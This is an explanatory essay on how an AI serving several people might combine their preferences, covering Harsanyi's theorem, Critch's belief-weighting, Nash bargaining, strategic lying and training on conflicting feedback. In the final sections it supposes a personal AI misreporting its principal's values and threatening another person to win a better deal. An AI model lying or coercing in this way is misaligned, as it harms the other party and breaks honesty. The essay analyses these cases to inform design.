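An AI that maximises the sum of utilities picks the lake, which is nobody's favourite. To defend that choice, we need a reason to add utilities and a reason to count a tenth of a point for Ann the same as a tenth of a point for Bob.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave the best-known reason for adding. For an AI that serves several principals, his theorem has three premises:

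- Each principal ranks gambles by expected utility.
- The AI also ranks gambles by expected utility.
- The AI obeys the Pareto principle for gambles. It prefers a gamble that is better for someone and worse for nobody, and it is indifferent between two gambles if everyone else is.

It follows that the AI's utility function must be a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, with a positive weight for each person:

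W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + a constant

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why with coin flips. Suppose Ann wants a guitar and Bob wants a bicycle. The AI could flip one coin and give both of them what they want on heads and neither on tails. Or it could give Ann the guitar on heads and Bob the bicycle on tails. Each of them has a 50% chance either way, so each is indifferent, and the AI must be indifferent too. Because it goes by expected utility,

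½W(both) + ½W(neither) = ½W(guitar only) + ½W(bicycle only)

If we set W(neither) to zero, W(both) is the sum of W(guitar only) and W(bicycle only). When only Ann's outcome varies, the AI has to rank gambles as she does, so W(guitar only) is a fixed multiple of her utility from the guitar. The same goes for Bob and the bicycle.

The theorem therefore excludes an AI that cares about equality for its own sake. Such an AI would prefer the coin flip that gives Ann and Bob the same outcome over the one that always leaves one of them with nothing.

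Maximising the sum also gives no weight to a fair chance. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, describe an objection that Peter Diamond raised in 1967. If a clinic has one place left and Ann and Bob would benefit equally, an AI that maximises the sum is indifferent between giving Ann the place and flipping a coin for it. Diamond thought the coin flip was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. Harsanyi replied that whoever decides for society should meet the ordinary standards of rationality, and Amartya Sen answered that the dispute is about what those standards are. An AI could satisfy everyone by flipping a coin when the benefits are exactly equal, but if Ann would benefit slightly more than Bob, an AI that maximises the sum would give her the place every time.

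### The missing weights

The theorem shows that weights exist but doesn't determine their values. If Bob's weight is 1, the AI picks the city when Ann's weight is below 0.75, the lake when it is between 0.75 and 1.75, and the mountains when it is above 1.75. Staying at home is the only option the theorem rules out, because it is worse for both of them than the lake.

We can't solve this by setting every weight to 1, because the weights, like α, have no meaning until we choose the units of utility. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that equal weights on a common scale follow if we add the premise that two outcomes are equally good when they differ only in who has which level of wellbeing. To apply this premise, we have to know when Ann's and Bob's lives are going equally well.

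Harsanyi originally accepted that everyone who makes moral judgements may have their own set of weights. Mongin and Pivato think he was right and regret that he later gave this up. On their view, an AI's weights express a moral judgement by whoever chose them, even if the AI follows Harsanyi's theorem exactly.

### When people hold different beliefs

Harsanyi assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose Ann and Bob can make a joint investment. If the summer is dry, Ann gains 20 units of utility and Bob loses 25. If it is wet, their outcomes are swapped. Ann is 60% sure of a dry summer and Bob is 60% sure of a wet one. Each expects to gain 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25 = 2 units, so both want to invest. But they lose 5 units in total whatever the weather. An AI that weights them equally would refuse, which violates the Pareto principle.

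According to Mongin and Pivato, Mongin proved in 1995 that this conflict is unavoidable in general. If two people differ in both utilities and probabilities, but agree on how to rank at least one pair of options, no AI can maximise expected utility and also follow every preference they share. To do both, it would have to weight Ann's utilities by her probabilities and Bob's by his, but an expected-utility maximiser has only one set of probabilities.

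One response is to stop deferring to agreements of this kind. Ann and Bob want the same investment only because their disagreement about the weather cancels out their conflict of interest. Mongin calls this "spurious unanimity". An AI could combine their utilities with its own best estimate of the weather instead of theirs, much as it might correct Nadia's beliefs about smoking without changing her aims.

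Even people who want the same thing and agree on how likely a plan is to achieve it can all be wrong. In a case adapted from Mongin and Pivato, a machine has a fault in part 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. Ann learns that it isn't in part 3, and Bob learns that it isn't in part 1. Each is now 96% sure that a repair that fixes only parts 1 and 3 will work. An AI that has heard from both knows that the fault is in part 2 and that the repair will fail.

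Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, lets people keep their different beliefs and asks what they would want a shared machine to do. He proves that if no other policy looks better to one of them without looking worse to another, the machine must judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs. It must also shift its weights towards whoever predicts its observations better:

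new weight ∝ old weight × probability the person gave to what the machine observed

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give the example of two people who will share a cake they haven't seen. One is 90% sure it's red and the other is 90% sure it's green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. A machine with fixed, equal weights splits the cake, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. Under Critch's rule, if the cake is red, the weights change from 0.5 each to 0.9 for the person who expected red and 0.1 for the other. The machine then gives the whole cake to the person who expected red, because that scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 and splitting it scores 20. Before they see the cake, both people prefer this rule, since each expects 27 from it and 20 from an even split.

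The rule amounts to a bet, which suits companies or governments that know what they are agreeing to but is harsher as a way to care for people. If Ann gives a probability of 0.6 to what actually happens each day and Bob gives it 0.5, then after 30 days her weight is 237 times his. Someone who has been misled or had little schooling could lose almost all claim on the AI's help. Critch assumes that the people already know one another's beliefs and still disagree, but an AI that cared about Bob would presumably show him the evidence before letting him bet his share on his predictions.

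### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Harsanyi (2008) points out in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that we compare people's utilities whenever we give a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. We make these comparisons by estimating how someone's upbringing, experience and temperament affect how much they enjoy things. The estimates can be badly wrong, especially for people whose background is unlike ours, but Harsanyi thinks this makes them uncertain rather than meaningless. He concedes that some comparisons may be hopeless. For example, if a group of people claim to love a very obscure kind of abstract art, an outsider may be unable to tell whether they really do.

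In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng also defends comparing utility between people, using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice as the unit. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk object that, with units of this kind, a more sensitive person would gain more from the same rise in income.

Gambles don't settle the matter either. If Ann were more cautious about risk, she might give the lake a number higher than 0.6 without enjoying it any more. Mongin and Pivato trace this objection to Sen, and think it shows only that gambles may fail to measure strength of preference.

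A designer who doesn't want to judge how much people enjoy things can rescale everyone's utilities by the same rule. The simplest rule is the 0-to-1 scale. Another divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, so that everyone's have the same spread. The results of both depend on which options the AI considers. Suppose it discovers a Himalayan trek that Ann would value at 2 and Bob at 0. To fit the trek on Ann's 0-to-1 scale, the AI halves all her numbers. The lake's total falls from 1.3 to 0.3 + 0.7 = 1, the city's falls from 1.2 to 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, and the trek scores 1. So discovering a trek that Ann would have loved makes the AI choose the city over the lake, though Ann prefers the lake.

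Rescaling does protect Ann and Bob from a third traveller, Carl, who says that every plan matters a thousand times as much to him as to them. If the AI took his numbers at face value, he would decide every holiday, but a 0-to-1 scale gives him the same range as everyone else. It also gives the same range to a person in agony who needs a painkiller and to somebody choosing between two flavours of ice cream. The AI can treat these cases differently only if it has evidence beyond the numbers people report, such as an injury or a medical record.

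In philosophy, a utility monster is someone who really does gain far more than others from every resource. If Carl's utility is 9 ln x and Ann's is ln x, an AI that maximises the sum gives Carl 90 of every 100 units. Anyone who thinks Ann deserves more than 10 is objecting to maximising the sum, and measuring utility more accurately wouldn't resolve that objection.

### Sums, the worst off and bargains

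The main alternatives to maximizing the sum are maximin, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, and imitating a fair bargain. John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution chooses the option with the highest product of people's gains over what they would get without an agreement. Suppose three other plans are available, and both people get 0 if they don't agree.

| Plan | Ann | Bob | Sum | Lower of the two | Product |
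|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | **0.4** | 0.16 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | **0.21** |
| R | 0.1 | 1 | **1.1** | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Each rule picks a different plan. Maximin is appealing because nobody loses out so that someone else can gain more, but it would reject R even if a thousand people would each gain as much from it as Bob.

The rules also require different information. As Harsanyi explains, to use a sum we must compare gains and losses between people, but not how well off they are overall. To use maximin, we must know who is worse off. Nash's product requires neither comparison. Multiplying all of Carl's numbers by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the ranking the same, so he couldn't gain by inflating them this way. But the product does depend on what people would get without an agreement, which can reflect power more than need.

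Adding up people's utilities can favour the worse off. Suppose we can measure wellbeing, and each person's utility is the square root of their wellbeing. They would then refuse a bet with even odds of doubling their wellbeing or losing it all. Two people with 5 units of wellbeing each have a total utility of about 4.5, compared with 3.2 if one has 10 and the other has none. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that, given Harsanyi's premises and impartiality, the right attitude to inequality between people matches the right attitude to risk within one life.

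Giving extra priority to the worse off on top of this can mean overruling everyone. Mongin and Pivato describe two gambles in which a coin decides who gets which of two utilities. The first gives one person 81 and the other 9, and the second gives them 64 and 25. Both people prefer the first, because it gives each of them 45 on average instead of 44.5. An AI that adds the square roots of their final utilities picks the second, since 8 + 5 is more than 9 + 3. It would be more cautious on their behalf than they are themselves, like the carer who refused the coin flip for a person who wanted it.

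### Lying about preferences

So far the AI has known what Ann and Bob want. Suppose instead that it has to ask them, and Bob says he values the lake at 0.3 when he really values it at 0.7. The lake's total falls from 1.3 to 0.9, and the city wins with 1.2. Bob gains 0.3 and Ann loses 0.4. Bob can gain by lying because the AI maximises the total of their reported values, which neither he nor Ann wants to maximise. In an assistance game with one principal, a lie like this would only hurt the person who told it.

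Changing the rule doesn't help much.

| Rule | Bob is honest | Bob reports 0.3 for the lake | Bob reports 0.1 for the lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum, 0-to-1 scale | Lake | City | City |
| Highest sum, equal spread | Lake | City | City |
| Best for the worse-off person | Lake | Lake | City |
| Highest product, if no agreement means staying at home | Lake | City | City |

Lying carries some risk. If Ann valued the city at 0 instead of 0.2, Bob's report of 0.3 would produce a tie between the city and the mountains, and he might get the plan he likes least. Ann can also lie. If both claim to value only their favourite, the mountains and the city tie at 1. Breaking the tie with a coin flip gives Ann an average value of 0.6 and Bob 0.5. If both had been honest, Ann would have done just as well and Bob would have done better.

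The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that this problem is general. *Complexity of Mechanism Design* explains that, with at least three possible outcomes, every rule except a dictatorship gives somebody a reason to lie under some combination of preferences. Allan Gibbard later extended the result to rules that use chance. Roughly, the only such rules that never reward lying are lotteries over procedures that each either let one person decide or limit the choice to two outcomes.

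These rules have drawbacks in the holiday example. Choosing Ann or Bob at random and booking that person's favourite makes lying pointless, but it produces the same coin flip between the mountains and the city and never selects the lake. Limiting the choice to the lake and the city also removes any reason to lie, but whoever picks the two options has most of the power.

The AI could also discourage lying by charging each person for the loss their preferences impose on others. Without Bob, Ann would go to the mountains, so he pays 0.4 if they go to the lake and 0.8 if they go to the city. He is left with 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 if he tells the truth and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 if he lies. But this assumes that money is worth the same to everyone, and a rich person could pay to get their way more easily than a poor one.

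### Several people teaching one machine

In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) apply Gibbard's result to machines that learn by watching people. Each person demonstrates a task, and the machine then does what it infers will maximise the sum of their rewards. The researchers show that for one common learning method, a computer can quickly work out the most effective misleading demonstration. As a real case of exaggeration, they cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which in 2016 learned racist language from pranksters in under 24 hours.

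Whether a person benefits from misleading the AI depends on who else is teaching it. In an earlier paper with the same title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) simulated two people teaching a robot to move around a grid. The second person did best by demonstrating honestly when their tastes overlapped, but did better by exaggerating when their tastes had nothing in common.

To discourage lying, Fickinger and colleagues have the AI learn from choices that have real consequences for the person making them. Suppose the AI lets Bob choose, for a trip of his own, between the lake and a coin flip between the city and home. The lake is worth 0.7 to him and the coin flip 0.5. If he lies by taking the coin flip, the AI concludes that he values the lake at no more than 0.5 and sends him and Ann to the city. He loses 0.2 on his own trip but gains 0.3 on the shared one, so he comes out 0.1 ahead.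 If his choice applies to two trips of his own, he loses 0.4 on them and ends up 0.1 worse off than if he had been honest.

Every rule for combining preferences is provably safe from lying if people care enough about the consequences of their own demonstrations. Smaller stakes also help. In a vote with three voters and three options, a third of all possible preferences give a voter a reason to vote strategically. This falls to a ninth if voters also receive the option they vote for as a direct reward. The remedy works less well for a powerful AI, because the consequences of a few demonstrations matter little compared with decisions that will affect someone for decades.

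Demonstrations also reveal favourites better than compromises. Ann would head for the mountains and Bob for the city, and the AI might never find out about the lake. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a machine that lets people take turns and rewards each option only the first time a person picks it, so that they move on to their next choices. It then chooses partly at random, with better odds for options that people picked early. They prove a limit on how far the result can fall short of the best total. But in the holiday example it would choose the lake only about a quarter of the time, no better than picking one of the four plans at random.

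### Training on conflicting feedback

A common way to train chatbots is to show people pairs of answers, ask which they prefer, and fit a single score to each answer. The fit uses the same model of imperfect choice as the example of Nadia's cigarettes, with r set to 1. If 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, the fitted scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The method would find the same gap if everyone slightly preferred A and sometimes chose B by mistake, so it treats disagreement as error. A chatbot trained only to get the highest score then gives A to everyone, no matter how much worse the other 40% find it.

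In the holiday example, if Ann and Bob compare every pair of plans equally often, the method's fitted scores rank the plans by how many comparisons they win. Ann and Bob disagree about whether the lake or the city is better, but both prefer either one to staying at home. The lake and the city therefore get equal scores, although the lake has the higher total utility. Ranking plans by wins is close to the Borda count that Dziewulski and Woźny suggested for combining two rankings.

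The method is also easy to manipulate. Bob can lower the lake's score by claiming to prefer staying at home to both the lake and the mountains, and Ann can lower the city's score by claiming to prefer staying at home to the city. If both do this, their reported rankings are exact opposites, so every comparison is a tie and staying at home scores as well as the other three plans.

For simple questions, more robust methods exist, such as taking the median. Suppose five people want answers of 100, 200, 300, 800 and 1,000 words. The average is 480 words. If the last person asks for 3,000, the average rises to 880, but the median stays at 300. When each person has one ideal length and likes answers less the further they are from it, nobody can move the median towards their ideal by lying. But an AI that uses the median ignores how strongly people feel, so the two who want long answers get 300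 words however much they care. Most preferences about answers also involve more than one dimension, in which case the guarantee can fail.

An AI can avoid some conflicts by leaving the final choice to people. Song and colleagues studied a single algorithm that makes shortlists for groups with different tastes. They compared maximising the groups' total utility with making every group better off than it would be choosing alone. The highest total always comes from an algorithm that doesn't randomise, but in some cases only a randomised one benefits every group, because a fixed shortlist may leave out the same people's favourite every time. Song and colleagues assume that the designer knows what each group wants, so their results don't show what would happen if people lied about their preferences.

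### A separate AI for each person

Many disagreements don't need a compromise. If 40% of people want answer B, a chatbot can give B to just those people. An AI that is loyal to one person doesn't need to weight different people's preferences in private matters, and that person has no reason to mislead it about their tastes. But Ann and Bob still have to agree on shared choices, such as where to go together, just as neighbours have to agree about noise and countries about pollution.

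Loyal AIs would have to negotiate over such choices, and each would have the same reasons to exaggerate as its principal. If Bob's AI serves only Bob and nothing else constrains it, it will report 0.3 for the lake, and it will probably be better than Bob at judging when lying is safe. An AI that refuses to lie could still stay silent about how much Bob likes the lake.

Suppose the two AIs reach the agreement that maximises Nash's product. If both people would otherwise stay at home, they go to the lake. There are two ways in which Bob could get the city instead:

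- His AI finds him a solo trip worth 0.6, while Ann's AI finds nothing better than home. His gain from the lake is then only 0.1, so the lake's product is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The city's is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.
- His AI threatens to do something that would leave Ann at −1 if they don't agree. The lake's product becomes 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12, and the city's becomes 1.2 × 1 = 1.2.

People with more capable AIs could therefore get better terms from everyone else, even if every AI were perfectly loyal. People with no AI might do worst.

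Critch worries that a couple with separate household robots may end up with robots that work against each other, and that countries that can't agree on a shared AI may race to build military ones, leaving less time to make them safe. He argues that people will share an AI only if it offers them more than they expect to get from their own, so the most powerful parties may insist on larger weights before they join.

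Personal AIs could handle private choices, while common rules could govern shared ones. A rule against threats would stop Bob's AI from frightening Ann into going to the city. The rule wouldn't stop Bob from benefiting from the solo trip, which harms nobody, so people would still have to decide how much influence over shared choices someone should gain from having a better AI.
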